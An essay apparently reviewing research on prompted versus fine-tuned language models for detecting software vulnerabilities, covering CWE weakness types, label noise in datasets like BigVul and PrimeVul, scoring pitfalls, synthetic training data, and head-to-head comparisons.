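# Prompted and fine-tuned language models for finding security flaws in code when training examples are scarce

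## Weakness types, code review, and the two ways to use a language model

A software vulnerability is a flaw in a program that lets an attacker do something the owner did not intend, such as reading private data or running code on the machine. People find such flaws by reading source code, running analysis tools over it, and feeding the program malformed input until it crashes. People now also use large language models to find them. *A Systematic Literature Review on Detecting Software Vulnerabilities with Large Language Models* (Kaniewski, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025) covers 227 studies of this approach from January 2020 to June 2025.

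There are two ways to use a language model to find security flaws. Fine-tuning continues the training of an existing model on code already labelled as vulnerable or safe, which changes the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output). Prompting leaves the weights unchanged and states the task in the model's input, along with any security knowledge that seems useful. Fine-tuning needs labelled examples, and many kinds of flaw have hardly any, so people often recommend fine-tuning for common flaws and prompting for rare and new ones. This advice is plausible but takes some care to check, mostly because "rare" and "new" cover several different problems and because the usual scores can hide failures on these flaws.

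### Weakness types

The public Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures list (CVE) numbers individual flaws in particular products. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public list which the American non-profit MITRE maintains, numbers the categories of flaw, called weakness types. Sheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs in Software Security*, illustrate the difference with Log4Shell, a flaw in a widely used Java logging library that let attackers run their own code on a server. Log4Shell is one vulnerability, CVE-2021-44228. The US National Vulnerability Database assigns it two weakness types, improper input validation (CWE-20) and uncontrolled resource consumption (CWE-400), though a different analyst might have picked others.

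In a use after free (CWE-416), a program gives back a block of memory it had requested and then keeps using the old address, though the block may now hold something else. In a short C example on MITRE's *CWE-416* page, the program frees a block and sets a flag when an error occurs. Further down, it passes the freed block to a logging function if the flag is on, but neither the line that frees the block nor the line that logs it looks wrong by itself.

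MITRE arranges the types in a hierarchy whose levels, from most abstract to most specific, are Pillar, Class, Base and Variant. There are ten Pillars. MITRE's *CWE Mapping Guidance* describes a Class as typically independent of any language or technology and a Variant as tied to an individual one. Use after free is a Variant. Its parent is a Base, "expired pointer dereference" (CWE-825), but in the simplified list that the National Vulnerability Database commonly uses, its parent is a Class, "operation on a resource after expiration or release" (CWE-672).

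How rare a weakness type is depends on which level of the CWE hierarchy is counted. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Key Insights* (2025), an analysis of 39,080 CVE records, lists 219 records for CWE-269, improper privilege management, but the total would have been 633 with all its child types included. A type that is rare in one study can therefore be part of a common type in another, so "rare" means little without a stated level and cut-off.

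The list also keeps growing. Version 5.0, released on 28 October 2026, added 16 weaknesses and brought the total to 956, according to MITRE's *News & Events* (2026) page.

### Where labelled examples come from

Most large collections of real flaws are built from commits (saved changes to a project's code) that fix a known vulnerability. *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* (Ding, Fu and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual method, which labels the earlier version of every function changed by a fixing commit as vulnerable, and labels the later versions and the untouched functions as safe. The weakness type comes from the CVE record. Nobody has to read the code, so the method yields hundreds of thousands of functions with little effort.

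Developers who fix a flaw often change neighbouring functions in the same commit, and the recipe marks those as vulnerable too. Ding and colleagues estimate that between 25% and 60% of the "vulnerable" labels in each of four such datasets are correct. Their own dataset, PrimeVul, accepts a function only if the fixing commit changed nothing else or if the database's description of the flaw points to it. Labels from these two rules were correct 86% and 92% of the time, respectively. Label noise probably hurts rare types most. A model can tolerate some noise when it has a thousand examples of a type, but with five examples, two or three wrong labels leave very little to learn from. A few common types make up most of every large real-world dataset, which leaves few examples of the others.

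A fixing commit also provides two versions of the same function, one from just before the repair and one from just after. Such a vulnerable-patched pair often differs by a line or two, which makes it a good test of whether a model responds to the flaw or to the surrounding code.

### Judging a function and reviewing a change

Risse, Liu and Böhme (2024), in *Top Score on the Wrong Exam*, surveyed 81 papers on machine learning for vulnerability detection and found that 88% of them define the task as deciding whether a single function contains a flaw. They object that this question often can't be answered from the function alone. For example, the function in CVE-2021-29599 cuts an array into equal parts and divides by the number of parts, so the program crashes if a caller passes zero. Whether any caller can pass zero depends on code elsewhere. Risse and colleagues found the same difficulty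 in more than 90% of the functions they examined from the most popular datasets, both vulnerable and safe. Classifiers still get high scores on those datasets, but so did a simple one that used only word counts, which suggests that much of the scoring comes from quirks of the data.

In code review, a reviewer instead has to decide whether a proposed change makes the program less safe. Researchers call the automated version just-in-time vulnerability prediction. *Toward Realistic Evaluations of Just-In-Time Vulnerability Prediction* (Nguyen, Le-Cong et al., 2025) sorts commits into those that introduce a vulnerability, those that fix one, and neutral ones, which are the great majority. The benchmark in *Benchmarking LLMs and LLM-based Agents in Practical Vulnerability Detection for Code Repositories* (2025) falls between the two tasks because it tests functions that a commit has added or modified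 and treats the code they interact with as part of the problem.

A reviewer can look up the callers, which answers the most serious part of Risse's objection, but *Beyond Function-Level Analysis* (2026) reports that simply pasting in surrounding code does little to solve the problem. Labeling is also harder, because someone has to trace each fix back to the commit that introduced the flaw. *VulContextBench* (2026) reports that tracing through the version history often identifies the wrong commit, so its 111 cases were all checked by hand. *One Strategy Does Not Fit All* (2026) points out that a yes or no is not much use to a reviewer, who also wants to know where the flaw is and why it is a flaw.

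### Forms of fine-tuning

The oldest form of fine-tuning updates every weight in the model. This takes a lot of computation, and Kaniewski and colleagues add that it could harm the model's ability to generalise. The popular alternative is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. It replaces a large weight matrix W with W + BA, where B and A are two thin matrices, and trains only B and A. If W is 4,096 by 4,096 and B and A have width 16, LoRA trains 131,072 numbers instead of about 16.8 million, or under 1% as many. A variant, QLoRA, also stores the frozen weights at lower precision to save memory.

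One can replace the language model's output layer with a small classifier that returns a score for "vulnerable" or one score per weakness type, or keep the model as a text generator and train it to write its verdict. *Llama-based source code vulnerability detection* (2025) got better results from the classifier. However, a classifier with one output per type cannot name a type that had no output during training. A yes/no classifier can still flag code with that weakness, and a text generator can at least write the type's name.

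Training examples can contain bare labels or written reasoning about why the code is unsafe. Human experts are expensive, so the reasoning usually has to come from another source. Kaniewski and colleagues describe work in which smaller models learn from structured reasoning supplied by a large "teacher" model. The reasoning is meant to teach general checks, such as finding where memory is freed and whether it is used afterwards, whereas a label only marks one function as unsafe.

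### Forms of prompting

A zero-shot prompt contains the task and the code but no worked examples. It can be as plain as "Is the following code vulnerable? Yes or No", or it can ask about one weakness type and describe it. A few-shot prompt adds a few labelled examples, which the prompter may pick at random, by weakness type, or by pairing a vulnerable function with its fix. *Retrieval-Augmented Few-Shot Prompting Versus Fine-Tuning for Code Vulnerability Detection* (2025) warns that mismatched or generic examples can make results worse.

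Retrieval automatically searches a collection of examples or security notes for those most similar to the code under test and adds them to the prompt. To measure whether the search worked, *Retrieve, Reproduce, Reveal* (2026) counts a retrieved item as a match if its weakness type is the same as that of the code under test, or is a parent or child of it in the CWE hierarchy. Step-by-step prompting asks the model to write out its reasoning before the verdict, and can be combined with any of the other methods.

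Of these, only zero-shot prompting needs no labelled examples, whether or not the prompt describes the weakness type or asks for step-by-step reasoning. Few-shot prompting and retrieval need fewer labelled examples than fine-tuning does, but they can't provide an example of a weakness type if none has been collected.

### Rare types, new types and unfamiliar code

"The model has not seen this before" can mean at least three things, and the remedies differ.

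A known weakness type with few labelled functions still has a CWE entry with a definition and often sample code. That definition was very likely in a general model's original training data, so a prompt can draw on it.

In November 2024, MITRE added CWE-1427 in version 4.16 of its list of weakness types. It covers programs that pass untrusted text into a language model's prompt without neutralising it. A classifier trained before then has no label for this type. A language model with an earlier training cutoff may have seen nothing under that name, so the prompt has to describe the weakness. New types vary in how much they differ from older ones. CWE-1427 closely resembles older injection flaws in which a program passes untrusted text to a database, so a model's training on those flaws might help it somewhat.

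Code can be unlike anything in the model's training data even if its flaw is of the most common type. It may use an in-house library or an unusual language, or belong to a project that began after the training cutoff. Describing the weakness type does little to help, because the model still has to work out what the code does.

These situations overlap, since new kinds of software tend to bring new kinds of mistakes. But an experiment that holds out a weakness type while testing on familiar projects is weak evidence about how a model handles unfamiliar code, and one that tests familiar weakness types in new projects is weak evidence about new weakness types.

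The claim under test is that prompting avoids the problems of both rare and newly recognised weakness types because it needs no examples of each type. A fine-tuned model has to learn use after free from examples of it, while a prompted model can work from a definition and its general knowledge of code. The argument does not imply that prompting helps with unfamiliar code, although people sometimes cite it as if it did.

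The argument for prompting when examples are scarce depends mostly on two assumptions. The first is that a model that can define a weakness can also find it in two hundred lines of C, which is much harder. The second is that fine-tuning teaches a model each weakness type separately. If training on common memory errors teaches a model to track when a program allocates and releases memory, the model will also get better at finding rare, related errors without any examples of them, and the advantage of prompting will shrink.

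### Keeping score

A detector that flags a flawed function has produced a true positive, and one that flags a safe function a false positive. Four standard measures follow:

- Precision is the share of flagged functions that really are flawed.
- Recall is the share of flawed functions that the detector flags.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).
- The false positive rate is the share of safe functions that the detector flags.

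Suppose a test set holds 1,000 flawed functions. Of these, 900 are of one common type, and the detector's recall on them is 0.9. The other 100 are spread evenly over ten rare types, with recall 0.1 on each. The detector finds 810 + 10 = 820 flaws, so overall recall is 0.82, but the average recall over the eleven types is only (0.9 + 10 × 0.1) / 11, or 0.17. Doubling recall on every rare type would raise overall recall only to 0.83 but the average over types to 0.26. A study that reports only overall recall therefore provides almost no evidence on the claim about rare types. The average over types is noisy, however, because with ten test functions per rare type, one lucky hit raises that type's recall by 0.1.

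Precision can also mislead because it depends on the base rate, the share of functions that are flawed. If 10 of 1,000 functions are flawed, a detector with recall 0.8 and a false positive rate of 10% finds 8 of the flaws and also flags 99 of the 990 safe functions. Its precision is 8/107, about 7.5%, so a developer reads about thirteen warnings to find one real flaw. On a test set with equal numbers of flawed and safe functions, the same detector would have a precision of about 89%.

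Real projects can be harder than this. Nguyen and colleagues found about one vulnerable commit for every 17 safe ones in FFmpeg, a video-processing project, and one for every 217 in the Linux kernel. They tested eight existing detectors, first only on commits that introduce or fix vulnerabilities and then on all commits. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and roughly the share of vulnerable commits for a random one. On Linux, the detectors' average fell from 0.805 to 0.016. The detector that did best in the first test got 0.005 in the second, about the same as random ordering. Some commits labeled neutral may contain undiscovered flaws, but it would take a great many of them to explain a drop of that size.

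Ding and colleagues suggest reporting the share of flaws a model misses when its false positive rate is held at or below 0.5%, a limit closer to what a developer would tolerate. The models they fine-tuned on PrimeVul in 2024, which were small by current standards, missed 89% to 92% of the flaws under this limit.

F1 can also mislead on balanced test sets. As *AEGIS* (2026) notes, a detector that flags every function gets recall 1.0, precision 0.5 and F1 0.67, with a false positive rate of 100%. Testing on vulnerable-patched pairs exposes this, because a detector gets a pair right only if it flags the vulnerable version and clears the patched one. It can also flag both, clear both, or reverse the pair by flagging only the patched version. Flagging everything gets no pairs right, but guessing by coin flip gets a quarter right and a quarter reversed. The net score, the share right minus the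 share reversed, is more informative because it averages zero for any detector that flags at random.

*A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model* (Cichoń and Dmitruk, 2026) tested 68 prompted models on such pairs. On the main set of 1,000 pairs, GPT-5.2 had the highest F1 of the seven models accessed through commercial APIs, 0.672. It flagged both versions in 82% of pairs and got 11% of pairs right. Grok 4.3, with nearly the same F1, got 25% right. Across all the benchmarks, F1 was strongly correlated with how often a model flagged both versions (0.86) and nearly unrelated to how often it got pairs right (0.16). For 37 of the 68 models, the net score was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Labs have since released stronger models, but the problem comes from how F1 is calculated, so it will affect them too.

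Risse's finding that most functions can't be judged vulnerable or safe in isolation may explain some of the models' failures on these pairs, but the function text does carry some usable signal that their written verdicts mostly miss. Cichoń and Dmitruk fitted a simple classifier to the internal activations of open models, and on pairs of matched length it ranked the vulnerable version above the patched one 78% of the time, where chance is 50%. However, the signal tracks code that patches add, and spotting an added check is easier than recognising that one is missing.

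## Audits of training data: how few examples rare weaknesses have

The argument for prompting starts from the claim that many weakness types have too few labelled examples to train on. Several groups have counted the examples and agree on this basic point.

### How the examples are spread over types

Li, Bui and colleagues (2025), in *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck*, merged seven public collections of vulnerable functions and their fixes. In most of the collections, the five to ten most common weakness types make up 55% to 80% of the samples. The common types differ between collections. Memory errors dominate BigVul and PrimeVul, which contain C and C++ code, whereas CleanVul and SafeCoder lean heavily towards web flaws such as cross-site scripting (CWE-79) and SQL injection (CWE-89). Merging them fills some gaps, because a type scarce in C code may be plentiful in web applications.

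Li and colleagues counted the samples in the merged collection for each of the 25 types on MITRE's 2024 list of the most dangerous weaknesses. The most common type, improper input validation (CWE-20), has roughly 3,500 examples, 166 times as many as the rarest, hard-coded credentials (CWE-798), which has 21. A hard-coded credential is a password or key written into the source code, where anyone who obtains the code can read it.

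Types outside the top 25 mostly have even fewer examples. Kaniewski and colleagues examined twelve datasets type by type. CVEfixes, which covers 27 programming languages, has examples of 272 types, but very few for most of them. In the real-world datasets, the 25 most common types account for around 80% of the labels, and many of the others have one or two examples. Another 555 types, more than half of the CWE list, have no vulnerable example in any of the twelve datasets, although MITRE allows analysts to assign them to vulnerabilities. Some of these gaps exist because the datasets store examples as single functions. Flaws that arise when several correct components interact badly rarely show up inside one function, so collecting more functions won't supply them.

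In *LIVABLE*, Wen, Gao and colleagues (2023) classed 253 of the 325 weakness types in the National Vulnerability Database's records from 2012 to 2022 as rare. For BigVul, they defined common types as those with more than 200 samples and rare types as those with fewer than 50, and 46 of 69 types were rare. The rare types in the national database had an average severity score of 7.01 out of 10, just inside the high band, so a detector that ignores them would miss some serious flaws.

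Newer and larger datasets also have most of their examples in a few weakness types. In October 2026, *VulValidate*, an audit that checks labels by running code, released 537,591 functions, of which only 15,890 are vulnerable. Three closely related memory errors (CWE-119, CWE-125 and CWE-787) account for a third of the vulnerable functions. If the rest were spread evenly over the other 150 types, each would have about 70 examples. Null pointer dereference (CWE-476) alone has 813, so most types have far fewer than 70.

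The ratio of 166 to 1 should be read with some care because improper input validation is a broad label. Kaniewski and colleagues point out that MITRE discourages analysts from using it for individual vulnerabilities. Its 3,500 examples cover many different mistakes, and some of them probably belong to narrower types that look rare in the count. The common type therefore has fewer examples than it seems to, and a few of the rare types may have more.

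### The one per cent figure

Code review comments are another source of examples, and SecureReviewer, a fine-tuned review system, mines them for training data. In *iCodeReviewer*, Peng, Kim and colleagues (2025) cite a finding that only about 1% of review comments concern security. They infer that it is hard to collect enough good examples of each security issue, and that fine-tuned review systems therefore can't adapt quickly to new issues. Their own system uses prompts.

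The 1% figure comes from *A Security Perspective on Code Review* (2016), in which Di Biase and colleagues studied one project, the Chromium browser. They traced 114 registered security issues and 71 missed ones back through the project's records, and found that 1% of the comments in the cases they analysed were about security. Peng and colleagues give the figure without naming Chromium, but *SeRe* (2026), a dataset of security-related review comments, does name it.

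Studies of other projects also find few such comments, though they count different things. *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (2021) searched 404,878 Chromium OS reviews by keyword and manually confirmed that 516 had caught a security defect, or about one in 800. The true number is probably higher because a keyword search misses some cases. *Security Defect Detection via Code Review* (2023) found 614 security comments among 20,995 from the OpenStack and Qt communities. A keyword search had already picked out those 20,995 as promising, so the share among all comments must be lower.

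This evidence does not fully support Peng's conclusion. One per cent of a million comments is ten thousand comments, which is plenty to train on if they cover the right types. The number of examples per type matters more than the overall share, and review comments are skewed towards some types. Reviewers in OpenStack and Qt most often raised race conditions and crashes. *SeRe* cites earlier work in which reviewers often missed cross-site scripting and SQL injection, the types that dominate two of the collections Li and colleagues merged. Fixing commits also supply examples, whether or not a reviewer commented on the flaw. The counts by type support the scarcity claim much better than the 1% figure does.

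### Why the raw counts flatter the data

Li and colleagues compared the "vulnerable" and "fixed" code in each pair after removing spaces and line breaks. The two versions were identical in 94% of the pairs in BigVul, a dataset that 50 of the 227 studies in Kaniewski's review used.

Li and colleagues started with 188,635 function pairs from BigVul and ended with 10,281 distinct pairs. Most of the pairs they removed were probably functions that BigVul itself labels safe, rather than bogus vulnerable examples. By Kaniewski's count, BigVul labels only about 12,000 of its 264,919 functions (4.5%) vulnerable. A commit that fixes a flaw leaves the safe functions unchanged, so their before and after versions match. All seven collections together shrank from 304,726 pairs to 100,745.

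Even those seven sources overlap. PrimeVul combines four earlier datasets, including BigVul and DiverseVul, and 69.8% of its samples also appear in DiverseVul. A study that trains on PrimeVul and tests on DiverseVul, or the reverse, without removing the overlap partly measures memorization.

Li and colleagues cite earlier audits that found 20% to 71% of vulnerability labels to be inaccurate, depending on the dataset, and Ding's estimates for the worst datasets are similar. Errors in the labels for weakness type matter more for counting rare weaknesses. Li and colleagues checked these labels against the National Vulnerability Database as it stood in December 2024. The labels matched for 75% of PrimeVul's samples, 71% of BigVul's and 43% of DiverseVul's. The main cause of mismatches was outdated or missing annotations, which distort a selection such as "all the use-after-free functions" in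 DiverseVul just as mislabelling would. The team corrected 12,127 labels in all.

Type labels can also inflate the apparent number of examples. In *VulValidate*'s release, 446,823 functions carry a weakness type, nearly thirty times the number that are vulnerable, because safe functions inherit the type of the commit they came from. Even a confirmed vulnerable function can have a different defect from the one on its label.

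Hand-checking gives cleaner labels, but people can check only a limited amount of code. SVEN, a carefully validated set of 1,606 programs, covers nine types of weakness. SecurityEval covers 69 types, with one to six examples of each.

### What the data do to a fine-tuned model

Li and colleagues built an independent test set called BenchVul, which has 50 vulnerable functions and their 50 fixes for each of the 25 most dangerous types of weakness. The first author checked every pair, and seven other researchers reviewed a sample of 275 pairs and judged 92% of them correct. Half the functions are safe, so random guessing gets an accuracy of about 0.5.

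The team then fine-tuned six models on each collection and tested them on held-back functions from the same collection and on BenchVul. The table shows the results for UniXcoder, a small code model from 2022 that was usually the strongest of the six. The "valid" column shows the share of each collection's samples that earlier audits accepted as genuine, cleanly isolated fixes.

| Training data | Pairs after removing duplicates | Valid | Accuracy on own test split | Accuracy on BenchVul | Accuracy on BenchVul's C/C++ part |
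|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigVul | 10,281 | 25% | 0.776 | 0.519 | 0.552 |
| VulnPatchPairs | 11,260 | 36% | 0.595 | 0.523 | 0.517 |
| CVEfixes | 17,235 | 52% | 0.713 | 0.607 | 0.621 |
| DiverseVul | 13,964 | 60% | 0.588 | 0.619 | 0.697 |
| PrimeVul | 4,704 | 86% | 0.549 | 0.64 | 0.706 |
| CleanVul | 42,063 | 91% | 0.665 | 0.695 | 0.674 |
| SafeCoder | 1,238 | – | 0.713 | 0.716 | 0.676 |
| TitanVul | 38,863 | – | 0.584 | 0.767 | 0.730 |

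The model trained on BigVul scored best of all on its own test split but performed close to chance on BenchVul. Its recall on BenchVul was 0.912 and its precision 0.511, which means that it also flagged about 87% of the fixed functions and could hardly distinguish them from the flawed ones.

Accuracy on BenchVul rises with the share of valid samples in the training set, which Li and colleagues take as strong evidence that clean data matter more than plentiful data. But the comparison covers only six datasets, which also differ in other ways. Only 230 of BenchVul's pairs are C or C++, so datasets that include web languages have an advantage. On the C and C++ pairs alone, DiverseVul and PrimeVul overtake CleanVul and SafeCoder. BigVul still does badly there, so language can't fully explain the differences in accuracy.

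Li and colleagues provide better evidence because they tested the effect of data volume directly. UniXcoder scored 0.647 when they trained it on all the public collections combined, with duplicates removed, and 0.716 when they trained it on SafeCoder alone, which has 1,238 pairs.

TitanVul, in the last row, is the team's own collection, made by having three language-model agents vet each pair in the merged data. The first agent used the code change, the commit message and the type label to judge whether the commit repaired a security flaw. The second challenged that judgement, and the third weighed both sides and gave a score from 0 to 3. The filter also aimed to drop pairs that a reader could not understand from the function alone. TitanVul produced the best scores, although its lead over PrimeVul on C and C++ is only about 11 functions out of 460.

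UniXcoder scored 0.584 on TitanVul's own test split but 0.767 on BenchVul, the independent test that was supposed to be harder. Li and colleagues interpret this as a sign that even a partly fitted model learns robust patterns from good data, but it seems at least as likely that BenchVul is easier. A person accepted a pair into BenchVul only if the flaw could be understood from the one function alone, and Risse and colleagues found that this is not true of most functions in the popular datasets. If BenchVul is easier, 0.767 is an optimistic estimate of how the model would do on ordinary code.

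### Manufacturing the missing examples

Cleaning the data leaves even fewer examples of rare weakness types, so researchers have turned to making new ones. An early example, the Juliet test suite, has artificial C and C++ files for 118 weakness types, but Kaniewski and colleagues warn that such injected patterns may oversimplify real flaws. Later tools insert flaws into real code. According to *Exploring and Improving Real World Vulnerability Data Generation* (2026), these tools can add only simple flaws that take a one-line change, and they overfit to the samples they start from. The same study prompted seven large language models to insert flaws instead, with success rates of up to 93% on synthetic code and 88% on real code.

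Most methods also need existing examples to copy. *LLM-based Vulnerable Code Augmentation* (2025) randomly picks a few real functions with a given type of weakness, shows them to a model along with a description of the type, and asks for new functions of 20 to 150 lines that contain the flaw within realistic logic. It repeats this with different examples and has a model check a sample of the output. This can turn ten examples into hundreds, but it can't be used for a type that has no examples.

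Li and colleagues' generator needs only the type's number and description. Four agents, all prompted language models, work in sequence:

1. The threat modeler invents a setting for the flaw, which includes the programming language, the software stack, the users and a way to attack. For hard-coded credentials it might choose a billing service written in Python whose source code a contractor can read. It keeps a record of earlier settings so as not to repeat them.
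2. The implementer writes a self-contained piece of code for that setting with a subtle but exploitable flaw. Its comments describe what the code is meant to do and keep quiet about the flaw.
3. The auditor looks for the flaw and writes a secure version, with comments that explain each change.
4. The reviewer compares the two versions and checks that the intended weakness is present in one and gone from the other.

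Claude 3.7 Sonnet did the writing, and GPT-4o then checked each pair independently.

The team added 100 generated vulnerable functions for each of the 25 types to TitanVul, an increase of about 6%, and retrained UniXcoder. Accuracy on BenchVul rose from 0.767 to 0.874. The largest reported gain was for hard-coded credentials, from 0.60 to 0.83, while code injection (CWE-94) was already at 0.96 and had little room to improve.

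Scarcity does not explain all the differences between types. Before the generated data was added, use after free scored lowest, at 0.58, though Wen and colleagues class it as common in BigVul. Command injection (CWE-77), which Li and colleagues list among the infrequent types, scored 0.93. A dangerous command is often visible in a line or two, whereas use after free depends on the order of events across a function. More examples may not help much with flaws like use after free.

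### Whether the gain holds on real flaws

The jump to 0.874 is questionable because BenchVul has the same gaps as the other datasets, and Li and colleagues filled them with the same generator they used for the training data. BenchVul includes 50 vulnerable functions with hard-coded credentials, but only 21 real ones existed, so at least 29 must be generated. The retrained model had been trained on 100 functions from the generator that produced most of the vulnerable functions in its test.

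The team made sure that no generated function appeared in both sets, but the functions could still share a style. *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025), a benchmark that also relies on inserted flaws, acknowledges that models might latch onto artefacts such as a sudden change of style. A more specific risk in the team's data is the auditor's comments, which explain what was wrong and why the new version is safe. The team describes no step that removes them, and if they stayed in, a classifier could use them to recognise the fixed version. The gain on hard-coded credentials was 23 more correct answers out of 100, but that number alone doesn't show whether the classifier learned the flaw or the style of the generated code.

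The revised paper, *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck*, presented at a software engineering conference in April 2026, partly answers this by scoring the real and generated parts of BenchVul separately. Without generated training data, the model trained on TitanVul scored 0.881 on the real part and 0.785 on the generated part. With generated data added to its training, it scored 0.932 on the real part.

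The remedy carries over to real code. The share of real functions that the model got wrong fell from about 12% to 7%, which a quirk of the generator's style can't easily explain. The gain is about five points, down from nearly eleven in the earlier version. The two versions are only roughly comparable, because both of the new TitanVul scores are above the old overall score of 0.767, so the team must have changed more than the scoring. In the revised version, the BigVul model's score still drops sharply, from 0.703 on its own test split to 0.493 on real BenchVul functions.

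I would trust this result more if another team had reproduced it on another benchmark. The real functions in BenchVul come from the same seven collections as TitanVul. Removing duplicates catches copies, but two functions from the same project, or even the same commit, could still end up with one in each dataset.

The real part of the benchmark has the fewest examples of scarce types, because the generator filled in the types that lacked real ones. For hard-coded credentials, at most 21 vulnerable functions and their fixes can be real. The five-point gain therefore comes mostly from types that already had a fair number of real examples. A stricter test would train only on generated examples of a scarce type and test on all the real ones. With 42 functions, its margin of error would be about 15 points either way, so it could detect a gain as large as the one reported for hard-coded credentials,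 but not one much smaller.

Generated data make the distinction between fine-tuning and prompting less clear. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote its examples from a definition, with no labelled functions to copy, and the argument for prompting depends on general models being able to do this. The same method would work for a weakness type that MITRE added last month, provided the model understood the description. That weakens the claim that fine-tuning has to wait for real examples to accumulate.

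Cost and privacy are two reasons to train a small model on examples written by a large one instead of asking the large model to review the code. *Distilling Lightweight Language Models for C/C++ Vulnerabilities* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2025) passes the knowledge of a large "teacher" such as GPT-4o to small models that can run where computing power is limited. Privacy matters because some companies can't send their code to an outside service. If neither reason applies, the large model could review the code directly, but its success at writing flawed functions to order doesn't prove that it would find flaws in someone else's code, which is harder. Li and colleagues fine-tuned all six of the models they tested, the largest of which had three billion weights, and did not report how Claude itself would have scored on BenchVul.

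## Head-to-head tests of prompted and fine-tuned models

Unlike Li and colleagues, several groups have tested prompted and fine-tuned models on the same functions. The fine-tuned models usually score higher, sometimes by a lot, but the gap depends heavily on the dataset, the form of fine-tuning and the effort put into the prompts. Hardly any of the groups report scores by weakness type, which are needed to evaluate the argument about scarce examples.

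### Adding examples to the prompt

In *Retrieval-Augmented Few-Shot Prompting Versus Fine-Tuning for Code Vulnerability Detection*, Trad and Chehab tested Gemini 1.5 Flash, a cheap Google model from 2024. They used functions with one or more of four weakness types: two kinds of buffer overflow (CWE-119 and CWE-120), pointer arithmetic errors (CWE-469) and null pointer dereferences (CWE-476). They removed every safe function, and their prompt told the model that the code was vulnerable and asked which of the four types applied. The test therefore measures how well a model identifies the type of flaw in code known to be vulnerable, and it doesn't penalize a model that would also flag safe code. The reported percentages are consistent with a test set of 1,000 functions.

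Gemini's F1 was 36% with no examples in the prompt, and its yes-or-no decisions on individual types were right 52% of the time, about the same as chance. Ten randomly chosen examples raised F1 to 66%, ten retrieved ones to 71%, and twenty retrieved ones to 74%.

Most of that gain came from having any examples at all. Random examples have no particular connection to the function under test, so they probably helped mainly by showing Gemini how this dataset uses its labels. For instance, CWE-120 is a special case of CWE-119, and a prompt that only lists both numbers doesn't show whether an overflow should get one label or both. The similarity search is also useful without a language model. When Trad and Chehab copied the labels of the most similar training function, they got exactly the right set of labels for 42% of functions, compared with 17% for zero-shot Gemini and 49% for Gemini with ten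 retrieved examples.

In *Llama-based source code vulnerability detection*, Ouchebara and Dupont tested the harder task of deciding whether a function is vulnerable or safe. They used Llama 3.1 8B, an open Meta model with eight billion weights, and drew equal numbers of vulnerable and safe functions from BigVul and, separately, from PrimeVul. Their figures imply about 1,100 test functions for BigVul. They chose the six examples in each few-shot prompt at random, by matching the test function's weakness type, or by retrieval.

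| Method | BigVul accuracy | PrimeVul accuracy | PrimeVul: flawed functions flagged | PrimeVul: safe functions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 0.399 | 0.510 | 91% | 89% |
| Six random examples | 0.588 | 0.640 | 44% | 16% |
| Six examples, matched by type | 0.582 | 0.648 | 44% | 14% |
| Six retrieved examples | 0.700 | 0.670 | 64% | 30% |
| Test-time fine-tuning | 0.780 | 0.690 | 78% | 39% |
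| Fine-tuning, written answer | 0.900 | 0.573 | 53% | 38% |
| Fine-tuning, classifier | 0.949 | 0.740 | 69% | 21% |
| Double fine-tuning | 0.970 | 0.768 | 85% | 32% |
| UniXcoder, fine-tuned | 0.943 | 0.770 | 78% | 23% |

Without examples, Llama flagged nearly every function in PrimeVul as flawed. With six random examples, it labeled most functions safe, including more than half of the flawed ones. Accuracy rose, but much of the change was in how readily the model flagged functions.

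The most interesting result for rare weaknesses is that prompts with three examples of the matching flaw type did no better than prompts with random examples. Choosing matching examples requires knowing in advance what kind of flaw to look for, which should be a large advantage. The result counts somewhat against the hope that a handful of examples is enough to make a prompted model good at a given weakness. Matching examples may still help larger models. They may also help with types that Llama knows less about, since the averages here come mostly from common types.

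### Adding training

The table includes two unusual forms of fine-tuning. Test-time fine-tuning retrieves the six labelled functions most similar to each test function and trains the model briefly on them before it classifies that function. These are the same examples that the retrieval prompt includes in the input. Double fine-tuning first trains the model on the whole training set, then adds the same brief training for each test function.

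Test-time fine-tuning beat retrieval prompting by eight points on BigVul and two on PrimeVul. Double fine-tuning reached 0.97 on BigVul, the highest score in the study and a gain of about 23 functions over a single round of fine-tuning, but BigVul's defects make a high score there weak evidence. On PrimeVul, which has cleaner labels, double fine-tuning only tied with UniXcoder, a model about sixty times smaller than Llama. Double fine-tuning also takes a lot of compute to run, since each function needs its own small training run and a large repository can hold tens of thousands of functions. Ouchebara and Dupont leave the analysis of compute to future work and note that all their scores come from a single split of the data.

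The ranking of the approaches also changed between BigVul and PrimeVul. Llama with ordinary fine-tuning and a written answer fell from 0.900 on BigVul to 0.573 on PrimeVul, while Llama with the retrieval prompt fell only from 0.700 to 0.670. One explanation is that fine-tuning picked up regularities peculiar to BigVul, which a model with six examples in its prompt has little chance to learn. Llama fine-tuned as a classifier held up better, scoring 0.740 on PrimeVul, so whether fine-tuning beat prompting on that dataset depended on the fine-tuning method.

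Trad and Chehab also found that some fine-tuned models beat prompting and others did not. They fine-tuned Gemini through Google's cloud service on 2,000 randomly chosen functions, which took 48 minutes and cost $36.61. The fine-tuned model's F1 was 59%, and the same model without fine-tuning scored higher when given two retrieved examples or five random ones. They also fine-tuned three small open models on their own hardware, and all three beat every prompt, with scores of 91% for CodeBERT, 90% for DistilGPT2 and 83% for DistilBERT.

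The retrieval prompt shows Gemini only twenty examples at a time, but they are chosen from the whole training pool, which was apparently larger than the 2,000 functions used to fine-tune Gemini. The comparison therefore doesn't quite test few labels against many, and someone with no labelled examples of a type of flaw could not reproduce the 74%. DistilBERT and DistilGPT2 did surprisingly well for models first trained on ordinary text rather than code, probably because the four labels in this dataset follow fairly shallow patterns that a small classifier can learn.

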